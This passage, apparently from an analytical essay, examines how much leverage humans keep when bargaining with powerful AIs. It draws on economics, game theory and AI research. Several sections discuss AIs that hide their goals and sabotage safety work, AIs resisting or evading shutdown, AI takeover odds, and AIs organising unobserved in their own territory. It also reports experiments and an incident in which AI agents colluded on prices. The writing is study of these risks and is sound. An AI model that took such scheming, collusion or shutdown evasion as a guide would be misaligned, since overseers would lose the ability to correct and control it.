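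The model describes a distant limit. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the machines, which would need between 16 and 23 doublings to catch up. But labour's share of income would be close to zero long before computing power reached the long-run limit that Restrepo cites, 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

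Two other papers give labour better prospects. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) supposes that machines remain very bad at some physical tasks that the economy can't grow without. Labour's share of income then settles at a positive level, and a strike by the people who do those tasks would hurt the economy. Cheap, capable robots would end that advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is human verification, because unchecked work by AI agents can look valuable while draining the economy. Human customers do need somebody to check that the work serves their purposes, but the argument is weaker for AIs with goals of their own, which can do the checking themselves.

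### Ownership

If people kept legal ownership of the computers, nearly all the income in Restrepo's model would go to the owners. Humanity as a whole would be very rich, though most individuals might not be. But legal ownership gives people leverage in a negotiation with AIs only if somebody will enforce it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enforcement depends on human labour too. States have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they tend to listen to them less. Even a dictator has to staff the police and the army with people, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated security forces would remove that restraint, and could also put down protests before they threatened the government.

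Humans could lose leverage without an AI seizing anything, because companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Using one institution to make up for the failure of another can also backfire. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but the government would no longer need revenue from its citizens, who would depend on it for everything they buy.

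*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. Institutions may also outlast the needs that created them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need people at all. Humans could keep legal title to their property but lose the protection it gives them if the courts and police that enforce it came to depend on AIs.

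### The off switch

Humans might not need a court if they can shut AIs down, because that ability raises the chance that they would win a conflict. The ability weakens if copies of an AI run on hardware that humans don't control, and as humans come to rely on AIs. If AIs run the hospitals, the electricity grid and the food supply, shutting them all down could kill a great many people, and an AI may reasonably doubt that humans would do it.

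The switch is also hard to negotiate over, because any deal about it shifts power between the two sides. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes less powerful, Goldstein points out, and humans could then demand better terms on everything else. Humans who gave up the switch in return for a promise would have only that promise to rely on. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights in 1967. The high ground would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage, which left little room for a bargain over it.

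### An AI's doubts about winning

An AI that probably can't win has a reason to settle. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AIs that hide their real goals and sabotage safety work, but have at most a 1% chance of gaining much control over the future. Such an AI expects a more capable successor to replace it soon, and its other options are poor:

- It could hope that the successor will share its goals, but this is unlikely, and impossible if what it wants is its own wellbeing.
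- It could weaken the developer's security and hope that a later AI will reward it. But it can't agree on terms with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research compares it to somebody who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will pay, which has worked out well for some traitors and badly for others.
- It could try to train the successor to serve it. The developer has already failed to give an AI the goals it intended, and the AI would have to do better in secret.

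Redwood Research proposes that the developer pay into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it knows about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until there were better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

The AI also has to believe that it will be paid. It can't sue, it may not remember the negotiation, and the developer can train it to hold false beliefs. A company also can't promise part of the distant future on behalf of all humanity. Small payments that the AI can check and use immediately avoid some of these problems. The developer can also offer more to make up for the risk that the AI won't be paid.

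This source of leverage disappears as the AI's chances improve. Redwood Research guesses that these chances will improve drastically once AIs can do all AI research by themselves, because such AIs would plan better and humans would lose much of their oversight. The period in which a deal makes sense could therefore be short. If progress is fast enough, an AI could go from being so well controlled that its developer sees no need to offer it a deal to being so capable that it would reject any offer the developer could make, all within about a month.

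How long human leverage lasts depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking everything, and the first 1% of resources would give it 90% of what it wants. It should accept a guaranteed 1%, because fighting would get it only 50% of what it wants on average. An AI with the same odds that valued every unit of resources equally would refuse any share below half, minus whatever a war would destroy. Uncertainty about its odds would not in itself change what that AI accepts. If it thought its chance of winning was equally likely to be 20% or 80%, it would bargain as though the chance were 50%.

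### AIs on the human side

An early AI can also help humans against later ones. Suppose an early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a later AI has a 30% chance, and humans have a 69% chance. With the early AI's help, humans could cut the later AI's chance to 10%. The early AI and humans would then have 90% together instead of 70%, and splitting the 20-point gain equally would give the early AI 11% and humans 79%.

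Humans have an advantage in this contest for allies because they can already negotiate openly, while the later AI can't make an offer before it exists. Humans lose this advantage if the two AIs turn out to have the same goals, or if the early AI learns that humans break their promises. An ally may also grow strong enough to become the next threat. Humans who rely on AIs for their defence have to keep giving those AIs something in return, and if they can't judge the help they are getting, they may be rewarding sabotage.

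### Today's deal and tomorrow's odds

Most of these advantages shrink as AI improves, so an AI that made a deal based on its current odds of winning a war would have reason to renegotiate as those odds rose. Both sides prefer some deals to war, but humans can't trust a stronger AI to keep them, which makes this a commitment problem.

Suppose the contested resources yield one unit of output every year, and both sides value next year's output at 90% of this year's. Owning everything forever is then worth 10 units today. A war would settle ownership for good and destroy 20% of the total value. Humans would win it today with 90% probability, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 units to them. But they know that a new generation of AI will cut their chance to 10% from next year on.

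Today, both sides would do better under a permanent split of 75% for humans and 25% for the AI than in a war. Humans would get 7.5 units instead of 7.2, and the AI would get 2.5 instead of 0.8. A year later, however, the AI could expect 7.2 from a war, so it would no longer accept 2.5. It would concede at most 2.8, which is worth about 2.5 to humans today. Even if the AI also gave them all of this year's output, humans would have only 3.5, less than the 7.2 they can expect from fighting now, so they do better to attack.

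Goldstein gives historical parallels. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because Russia was growing stronger. The rising side may see the attack coming and strike first. While humans still control the hardware, they could act early without a war, by cancelling the next training run. But that takes agreement among competing developers and states.

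As Goldstein reports, Fearon (1996) argued in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that rational parties may still be able to keep the peace if power shifts continuously. Suppose the human chance of winning falls by 3 percentage points a year instead of collapsing. Waiting a year and then fighting with an 87% chance of winning is worth about 6.3 units to humans today, compared with 7.2 for fighting now. The AI can make up the difference by leaving humans 94% of this year's output, and slightly less each year after that. Humans don't have to trust the AI, because it never has to promise anything beyond the current year.

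This avoids a war, but humans still lose most of what they had. After 27 years, their chance of winning a war has fallen to about 10%. If it stays there and the AI concedes only what it must, humans get 8% of the output.

The shift also has to be very gradual for peace to hold. In this example, peace fails if humans' chance of winning a war falls by more than about 3.9 percentage points in the first year, because even the whole year's output would be too little to compensate them. If war would destroy only 0.1% of the resources, the limit is about 1.1 points. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, sometimes after a delay. In the example, patience alone can make a slow shift lead to war. If both sides value next year's output at 99% of this year's and war would destroy 20% of the resources, the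 limit falls to about a third of a point a year.

Goldstein expects AI progress to be less smooth than this, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AIs will help to build better AIs. One remedy is to slow the shift in power deliberately. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't limit its future strength, as states do when they demilitarise a border or abandon a weapons programme to avoid an attack. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, but sees no obvious compromise over whether AIs may improve themselves, because any permitted improvement shifts power. The arithmetic suggests that a compromise could work if it kept improvement slow enough. A bigger obstacle is that the AI negotiating the compromise may not be able to carry it out, because developers decide when to train the next model, and a rival developer may not have agreed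 to the compromise.

### Losing weight under a deal that everyone keeps

Humans could lose influence even if nobody broke or reopened the agreement. If the parties have different beliefs, an efficient machine shifts its priorities over time. Under Critch's rule, it multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed, so weight moves towards whoever predicts the observations better.

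This happens because people who disagree have a reason to bet. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer the bet. A robot that gave their utilities fixed weights could not offer them anything as good.

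In a compromise goal, the parties in effect bet their weights on their predictions. Suppose humans and an AI start with equal weights, and the machine pursuing that goal then makes five observations, each of which the AI thought 90% likely and humans thought 60% likely. The human weight is then 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.9⁵), or about 0.12.

| Observations | Human weight | AI's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
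| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A small loss of weight can matter a great deal. When the options were worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), a party got 7 with a weight just above 0.3 and nothing with a weight just below it. Here, the humans' weight would fall below 0.3 at the third observation.

Humans might sign such an agreement willingly because they would expect to gain from it. If the first observation goes against the AI, the human weight rises to 0.8. Humans think there is a 40% chance of that, so they expect their weight to average 0.56 after one observation. The AI, using its own probabilities, also expects 0.56 for itself, and they can't both be right. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, about 18 of the first 20 observations will go its way, and the human weight will fall to about 0.01.

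Humans could avoid this by adopting the AI's forecasts if they were convinced before the agreement. Both sides would then give every observation the same probability, and the weights would stay equal. Being convinced afterwards wouldn't help, because in Critch and Russell's theorem the weights shift according to the beliefs the parties held when they created the machine. If humans changed their minds after two observations, their weight would keep falling as though they hadn't.

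Humans may also have to give something up to get the forecasts early. Critch suggests that one party might trade some of its weight for what the other knows. The AI may have a reason to lie about its beliefs, and Critch leaves open how to prevent that. If humans accepted all its forecasts, they would be accepting its estimate of who would win a war, and that estimate largely determines what they can ask for.

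Humans could instead refuse to bet and insist on fixed weights. Both sides might then miss out on a gain they expect from betting, as Alice and Bob would if they shared the cake. But the bet yields a total of 30 and sharing yields 40, whatever colour the cake turns out to be. The bet appeals to Alice and Bob only because they disagree about the colour. If humans suspect that the AI is the better forecaster, they should prefer fixed weights.

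## What changes when many AIs bargain at once?

So far the AIs have mostly formed one side of the bargain and humans the other. With more parties, the human share also depends on who counts as a party and whose consent the deal needs.

In the simplest case, everyone must agree, nobody gets anything without a deal, and each party values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Nash's rule maximises the product of all the parties' gains, so here it divides the total equally. If humans bargain as one party with two AIs, each of the three gets a third. If the AIs merge into one party, humans get half. If humans bargain with 999 copies of an AI, each counted as a separate party, humans get 0.1%.

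The same thing happens if all the copies share one goal. Each copy then gains from everything the AI side receives, so if h is the human share, the product of the gains is h(1 − h)⁹⁹⁹, which is also largest at h = 1/1000. Counting one utility function 999 times has the same effect as giving a single party a bargaining exponent of 999.

However, adding more bargainers reduces only humans' share of the surplus from a deal. If humans could secure 10% of the resources without a deal and the copies could secure nothing, humans would keep their 10% and get a thousandth of the other 90%.

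### Does it pay to merge?

The two AIs get two thirds of the total as separate parties but only half after merging. Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can lose by bargaining as a group, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) repeats Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's explanation that members who merge exchange their several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsider. In Vidal-Puga's own model, a bloc keeps all its members' chances to make proposals, so two merged AIs make two thirds of the proposals and humans again get only a third.

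The paradox arises when nothing can happen without everyone's consent. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues find that bargainers don't gain by merging in such cases but can in others. In a three-player example that Vidal-Puga discusses, each of the first two players can make 1 alone. If those two can make 2.5 together without the third, bargaining as a unit raises each one's expected payoff from 1.219 to 1.250. If they can make only 2 together, it lowers each one's expected payoff from 1.135 to 1.125.

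Even where the paradox applies, a bloc can get around it. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* considers three people dividing a sum of money. The first values every unit equally, and the other two are risk-averse, with utilities equal to the square root of what they receive. Nash's rule gives the first person half and the others a quarter each. If the risk-averse pair sends one equally risk-averse representative, its total falls from a half to a third. But if the pair signs a contract that ties one member's pay to the square of their joint winnings, that member bargains as if it weren't risk-averse, and the pair gets two thirds.

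Humans can't count on gaining when AIs merge, because AIs that can sign binding contracts with one another could keep bargaining as separate parties whenever that would get them more than merging.

Humans could also increase their share by bargaining as more parties. If all 193 member states of the United Nations bargained separately with two AIs, the equal split would give humans 99%. Neither side would accept the other's way of counting, so they would argue instead about who can block the deal. One AI copy among 999 can't block it if the other 998 can do its work, and neither can a small state if everyone else can proceed without it.

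In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo describe two groups that negotiate a treaty, which each group must then ratify by some majority of its members. A group's total share doesn't depend on its size but rises with the majority it requires. Under these rules, an AI would gain nothing by copying itself, while humans could gain by requiring more of their governments to approve the treaty.

### When the AIs can leave humans out

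In all of these cases, humans hold or share a veto over the deal. Now suppose two AIs can produce 99 units together and 100 with humans, while no other group or single party can produce anything. An equal three-way split would give the AIs 66.7 units between them, so they would do better to leave and keep their 99.

A split is in the core if no group of parties can make all its members better off by walking away. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise among agents who can't communicate, shows that the Nash solution can fall outside the core. Here, every split in the core gives the AIs at least 99 units, leaving humans at most 1.

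The Shapley value instead gives each party its average contribution. That is the amount the total rises when the party joins, averaged over the six orders in which the three parties could join one at a time. Humans add one unit if they join last and nothing otherwise. They join last in two of the six orders, so they get a third of a unit. An AI adds 99 or 100 units if the other AI has already joined and nothing otherwise, so each AI gets 49.83 units.

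The Shapley value rewards contribution, which is one of the things people mean by merit. But it measures a party's contribution by what the others would lack without it, so a party that becomes replaceable loses merit by this standard as well as power. Humans may have built the power grid and written everything the AIs learned from, but none of that counts once the AIs can carry on alone. If production needed all three parties, the Shapley value would give humans 33.3 units. Their share can fall to a hundredth of that, even if they work as much as before, because the AIs have learned to manage without them.

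One rule gives the outsider much more. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) adapt Nash's rule to cases where groups can leave. They still maximise the product of gains, but only among deals that no group would leave. They also assume that a breakaway group would divide its output by the same rule, so two AIs that left would get 49.5 units each. They would leave only if both gained, so giving one of them 49.5 units is enough to prevent it. The other AI and the humans then split the remaining 50.5 units equally.

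| Rule | First AI | Second AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule, everyone must agree | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Nash's rule, restricted to the core | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 |
| Vohra and Ray's rule | 49.5 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| Shapley value | 49.83 | 49.83 | 0.33 |

The 25.25 depends on Vohra and Ray's assumption that the breakaway pair must split equally. Without it, the second AI could offer the first 60 of the 99 units they can make together and keep 39, and both would be better off. Humans would get their quarter only if the AIs insisted on equal splits even when both would profit from an unequal one.

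### Humans as a needed ally

Humans seem to be in a much better position if the AIs need partners but don't especially need each other. In another of Vohra and Ray's examples, any two of three parties can produce 80 units, all three can produce 100, and one alone can produce nothing. The core is now empty, because each pair would have to receive at least 80, which requires a total of at least 120, and only 100 is available.

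If two AIs agree to split 80 units equally and leave humans out, humans can offer one of them 45 and keep 35. The abandoned AI can then make its own offer, and the offers can continue this way. The Shapley value gives humans 33.3 units, a hundred times as much as in the previous case. Vohra and Ray's rule gives two parties 40 each and the third 20, but it doesn't determine which party gets 20.

(A theorem says that the Shapley value lies in the core when a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns against relying on it for the teams of AI agents that it studies, whose skills can overlap.)

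The example assumes that humans are as useful to each AI as the other AI is. That may be true for a while, but the offer of an alliance, like the other kinds of leverage, is most valuable early on.

A pact between AIs could also leave humans worse off than no cooperation. Treutlein notes that cooperation between two parties can harm a third in this way. Vohra and Ray model a race among three identical firms for a prize. If joining forces makes firms productive enough, a pair can expect a payoff worth more than two thirds of the prize. All three can still form a consortium, but it has to give two members more than a third each to stop pairs from leaving, so the third member gets less despite being identical.

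Being left out of an agreement can be an advantage. In Vohra and Ray's model of pollution control, three identical countries would each get 3.46 from an equal treaty among all three. A country that stays out while the other two cooperate gets 3.50, because it enjoys the cleaner air without contributing to it. Each country therefore prefers to be the outsider, and the treaty fails. Humans outside an AI pact would benefit in this way only if the AIs produced something that humans could enjoy without contributing to it.

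### Would copies stick together?

Whether an AI's copies face humans as one party or many depends partly on what the copies want. If they all want the same forest restored, they have nothing to bargain over among themselves, but if each wants resources for itself, they compete with one another as they would with any other agent.

Current models do not reliably favor their own kind. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player received 10 points a round and could put some into a common pot. The pot grew by 60% and was split equally, so contributing increased the group's total but reduced the contributor's own. The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and told others, falsely in the two-player games, that they were playing themselves.

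When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if it thought it was playing against itself. When both were told to maximise their own points, it contributed 3.0 points more. After the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasoning, nearly all the differences shrank to less than a point.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions.

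But models from the same developer don't cooperate at a consistent rate across releases. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An alliance that humans formed with one model might not last once the next model replaces it.

Affonso's results from the last round of a ten-round game matter even more for humans looking for an ally. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Humans who are losing their power to retaliate need an ally that will still cooperate without that threat, and they could not have identified one from the first nine rounds. A cooperative model also does not necessarily ask for less, since models'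 demands in bargaining games bore no relation to how often they cooperated.

### Do AI agents collude?

Markets provide the best evidence on whether AI agents band together at an outsider's expense. Sellers who keep prices high are in effect a bloc, and their customers are the outsiders.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. The agents couldn't talk to each other and didn't know the demand for their products. Each saw its own results and, in most versions, its competitors' past prices. Two agents with instructions to maximise long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, and their stated reasons emphasised avoiding a price war. The researchers then varied the sellers:

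| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the agents had different time horizons or information, and nearly disappeared with five sellers. This somewhat supports the hope that many differently trained AIs would find it hard to combine against humans. But differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. A group of AIs with unequal abilities may be no easier to divide than a group of equals. The agents also had to coordinate through prices alone, whereas AIs negotiating a compromise goal could talk to each other.

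At least one model has proposed collusion without being told to when it had the chance to talk to other agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to rival agents and later remarked that its coordination had worked.

Such arrangements can be hard to break once formed. In the *Sticky Collusion* (2026) experiments, agents that had begun to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had. When the researchers replaced one partner, the remaining agent kept colluding, and it drew in newcomers, including other models, while the reward was still available. Wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often didn't. If humans tried to break up a bloc by replacing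 its worst member, the replacement might soon join in.

Forming a stable coalition is harder for language models than matching a price. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with two or three agents were too small to study coalitions, and reports 2,400 episodes. It introduces a prompting method, Coalition-of-Thought, that made the groups significantly more stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, and counts them as stable when no single agent wanted to change groups. The groups were stable in 58.4% of cases with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and in 73.2% when each agent also looked a few steps ahead to compare staying with leaving.

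These tests check only whether a single agent would leave, so they don't show whether the outcomes were in the core, meaning that no group would leave either. But the improvement came from changing the prompt, so humans are unlikely to be protected for long by AIs being bad at forming coalitions.

### People and animals without a seat

People may be represented in the bargaining by an AI that has goals of its own. Suppose this delegate wins a third of the resources for people and decides how to spend them. If it values each unit spent on people at 0.4 and each unit spent on its own project at 0.6, it will spend everything on the project and leave people with nothing, for the same reason that a 60-40 merger can produce only paperclips. If both concerns instead have logarithmic returns, with the same weights, people get 40% of the third, or about 13% of the total.

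Humans might not find out in time that they are losing out. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were doing worse. If a few companies supply most of the world's AI, the AI bargaining for humans may also be a copy of the model it is bargaining against. The pricing experiments suggest that similar agents can settle into an arrangement that suits them both without communicating.

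Yet a delegate with exactly human preferences isn't ideal either, because humans are cautious and Nash's rule gives a cautious bargainer a smaller share. The best delegate would be more willing to take risks in bargaining than the people it represents, and would then give them everything it won.

Animals, future people and perhaps many AI systems have no delegate and can't refuse a deal, so they count only as far as some bargainer cares about them. Tomasik imagines a company that trains its robots with an effective algorithm that makes them suffer. Campaigners for robot welfare want a ban, and the legislature compromises by allowing the algorithm only when the company shows an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer less as a result, but how much less depends on the campaigners' strength, not on how much the robots were suffering.

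Animals can't bargain, so their weight in a compromise goal depends on how much the bargainers care about them. It is the sum of each bargainer's weight multiplied by how much that bargainer cares about animals. Suppose that, on agreed scales, humans have a weight of 0.1 and animals make up a fifth of what they care about. Humans then contribute 0.02 to the animals' weight. If an AI with the other 0.9 gives animals a twentieth of its concern, it adds 0.045, more than twice what humans contribute. A bargainer that wants animals to suffer would subtract from the total.

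Humans who could no longer bargain for themselves would be in the same position. The number of AIs bargaining would then matter less to them than whether a powerful AI cared what happened to people.

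## Can humans be protected by fixing in advance what happens if talks fail?

Nash's rule starts from what would happen if talks failed, so humans might get better terms by changing that outcome. In Tomasik's frontier, v = 100 − u²/100, u now stands for the humans' utility and v for the AI's. If failed talks mean a fight that humans have a 1% chance of winning, the fallback is (1, 99) and the deal gives humans about 6.1. If failed talks instead lead to a protected division worth 50 to each side, the same rule gives humans about 60.8 and the AI about 63.1.

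But the AI could get 99 by fighting, so it would let the talks fail and then attack the protected division unless it expected to gain nothing by attacking. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, the protection works only if its chance of success is below 50%, because respecting the division gives it 50. An AI with a 60% chance would refuse to sign the deal worth 63.1 to it, even though it would have no reason to break that deal once signed. Failed talks would be worth 60 to it, and Nash's rule would then give it about 73.

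Humans can gain a little even if the odds of winning a fight stay the same. An AI with a 99% chance of winning will respect any default worth at least 99 to it. The best of these for humans is (10, 99), which lies on the frontier and so leaves no surplus to divide. Agreeing on it would raise the humans' share from 6.1 to 10. They could get 31.6 if the AI's chance were 90%, and 3.2 if it were 99.9%. A new default can therefore win humans the whole surplus from avoiding a fight. To get more, they need a design that makes fighting worse for the AI. Someone must enforce that design, both sides must be able to check that it is in place, and it must still hold if the AI grows stronger after signing.

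### Returning control to humans

One simple default is that the AIs involved stop working and humans take back control. If this outcome is worth 60 to humans and nothing to the AI, Nash's rule gives humans 81 and the AI 34.

But a default that leaves the AI with nothing also gives it no reason to comply. If it has a 5% chance of evading the shutdown and taking over, resisting is worth 5 to it and complying is worth 0. Humans could instead promise to keep a copy of it and fund a project it wants, so that complying is worth 10. The AI would then do better by complying, and the deal under Nash's rule would still give humans 78, only three points less than with the harsher default.

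The people who control the hardware would enforce this default for as long as they control it. They can see whether a data centre is running, but they can't easily tell whether a copy is running somewhere else. The AI, in turn, must trust people to compensate it after they switch it off. That compensation also has to grow with the AI's chance of defeating the shutdown. An AI with a 10% chance needs a default worth 10, while one with a 99% chance needs nearly everything, so "returning control to humans" would leave humans with very little.

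### A veto or a fixed holding

Humans could insist that no successor gets built, and no compromise goal takes effect, without their consent. Such a veto makes the existing arrangement the fallback, so the veto is worth only as much as that arrangement. Suppose AIs still mostly do what people ask, and carrying on this way is worth 40 to each side. Nash's rule gives humans 60 and the AI 64. Some years later, AIs run most of the economy, and carrying on is worth 5 to humans and 90 to the AI. Even if everyone has respected the veto throughout, the rule now gives the AI 96 and humans 20, a third of what it gave them before.

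A fixed holding, such as a region that belongs to people whatever happens, does not shrink in this way. It may also be easier to police. Goldstein argues that warring states can limit their wars partly because both sides recognise the same lines, such as borders, cities and the difference between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no cities, civilians or land, so humans may have nothing to spare in return for AIs sparing theirs. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AIs their own territory. Either side could then see when the other had crossed the border, and the AIs would have something to lose.

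Territory would also help AIs to organise. Goldstein describes how they might start with strikes at the companies that employ them, then pool their money, and eventually pay for police forces that could resist a small state. In a region that humans don't enter, they could do this unobserved. Humans could demand the right to inspect it, but the AIs might reasonably ask for the same right in the human region.

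Humans might also secure a minimum amount of resources by giving up something they value less. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example. Annie values every unit of resources equally. Bob has logarithmic utility, so for him going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each will have 100 units if the world turns out rich and 10 if it turns out poor, and the two outcomes are equally likely. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the world is rich and Annie will give Bob 8 if it is poor.

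| | Rich world | Poor world | Worth as much as a certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob, no deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Humans are probably more like Bob, since their most urgent wants take few resources, and an AI that wants as much of something as possible is more like Annie. They could agree that the AI gets most of the galaxies if settling space proves practical, and that humans get most of the Earth if it doesn't. But if settling space proved impractical, the AI would have to hand over four fifths of what it had left, and it would do so only if somebody could force it to.

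### Contracts and property for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans would be safer if AIs could own property and make contracts. They start from a world in which AIs have no legal standing, and each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. The payoffs are illustrative, with the humans' first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
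|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 that peace would bring.

Contracts make peace more valuable because they let people and AIs trade. Suppose trade is worth another 3,000 to each side, which raises each side's payoff from peace to 6,000. An AI that expects humans to leave it alone now does better by leaving them alone too, since an attack would get it only 5,000. War is still possible, because a side that expects an attack should still attack. With these numbers, each side keeps the peace if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below a half.

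This design is attractive because it needs no force stronger than both parties. Courts can settle small disputes, and the prospect of future trade discourages a large betrayal. A public record of contracts kept and broken would also give each side evidence about the other. However, trade has to be worth more than 2,000 to the AI, or attacking is again its best choice. In Restrepo's model of an economy that can manage without human labour, people have less and less to sell that AIs couldn't make for themselves. Contract rights would then protect humans only for about as long as they were useful to AIs.

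They would also make the AIs stronger bargainers. An AI with savings can hold out for better terms, and can spend its savings on whatever would help it in a fight. Goldstein's paper on war goes further and considers citizenship for AIs in existing countries, or a separate democratic state for them. Voting rights raise the question of how to count copies. If each copy had a vote, an AI could run enough copies to win a majority and repeal every guarantee.

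Microsoft takes the opposite position in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, the code declares the models "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for them. Denying that the models are conscious doesn't answer Salib and Goldstein, because they want the rights for the sake of human safety. Companies aren't conscious either, and they can own property and sue. Microsoft's stronger reply would be that an AI that stays under human control never reaches the situation in the table.

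### Growing in step

Another way to keep an attack from being worthwhile is to prevent either side from getting far enough ahead. Forethought considers this for two great powers that agree to expand in proportion, watch each other closely, and respond to any attempt to pull ahead. This works only if each can see what the other has, both care enough about the future, and no single breach can be decisive. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons worked in roughly this way, using satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance.

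A treaty with a fixed inspection schedule gets weaker as technological progress speeds up, even if the inspectors do their job perfectly. Suppose both sides agree to double their computing power once a year, but one secretly doubles it every six months. With inspections every three months, the cheat is at most 19% ahead when an inspector arrives. If progress speeds up so that the agreed rate is one doubling a month and the cheat manages two, the cheat has eight times the other side's computing power after three months.

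Two rivals can also agree to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, which left each country exposed to retaliation and gave it less to gain from a breach. Forethought suggests that both powers might keep a way to disable the other's AI systems, though using it would mean losing their own. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The main weakness is that the technologies that would let one side break away might be easy to accumulate in secret.

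Human brains don't double every year, so the human side could grow only through AIs that worked for it. A balance between humans and AIs would then be a balance between two groups of AIs, and it would last only as long as the group working for humans stayed loyal.

Forethought also looks at ways to bind the parties more tightly:

- Each could put its response to a breach in the hands of an AI system that would carry it out even when doing so no longer served any purpose.
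- Each could install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke the terms.
- The two could jointly build a force, run by AIs, that was strong enough to stop either.

With the first two, the other side still has to find out what the systems would really do, so the problem of inspection is moved, not solved. The joint force has a worse history, as there has never been a world police force, partly because an enforcer strong enough to be credible is also the best thing to capture. Forethought hopes that AIs could run one that was tamper-proof and easy to verify, and is on balance hopeful that a deal between great powers could hold.

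For a deal between humans and an AI, the joint force looks close to circular. Humans would need an enforcer that was stronger than the AI and that they could be sure would follow its instructions. If they could build that, they could probably have made the first AI trustworthy too. Guarding a border is a narrower task than looking after everyone's interests, so the enforcer might be easier to get right. But humans would want a capable AI's help to build it, and the most capable one available might be the AI it was meant to restrain.

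### Training AIs to accept correction

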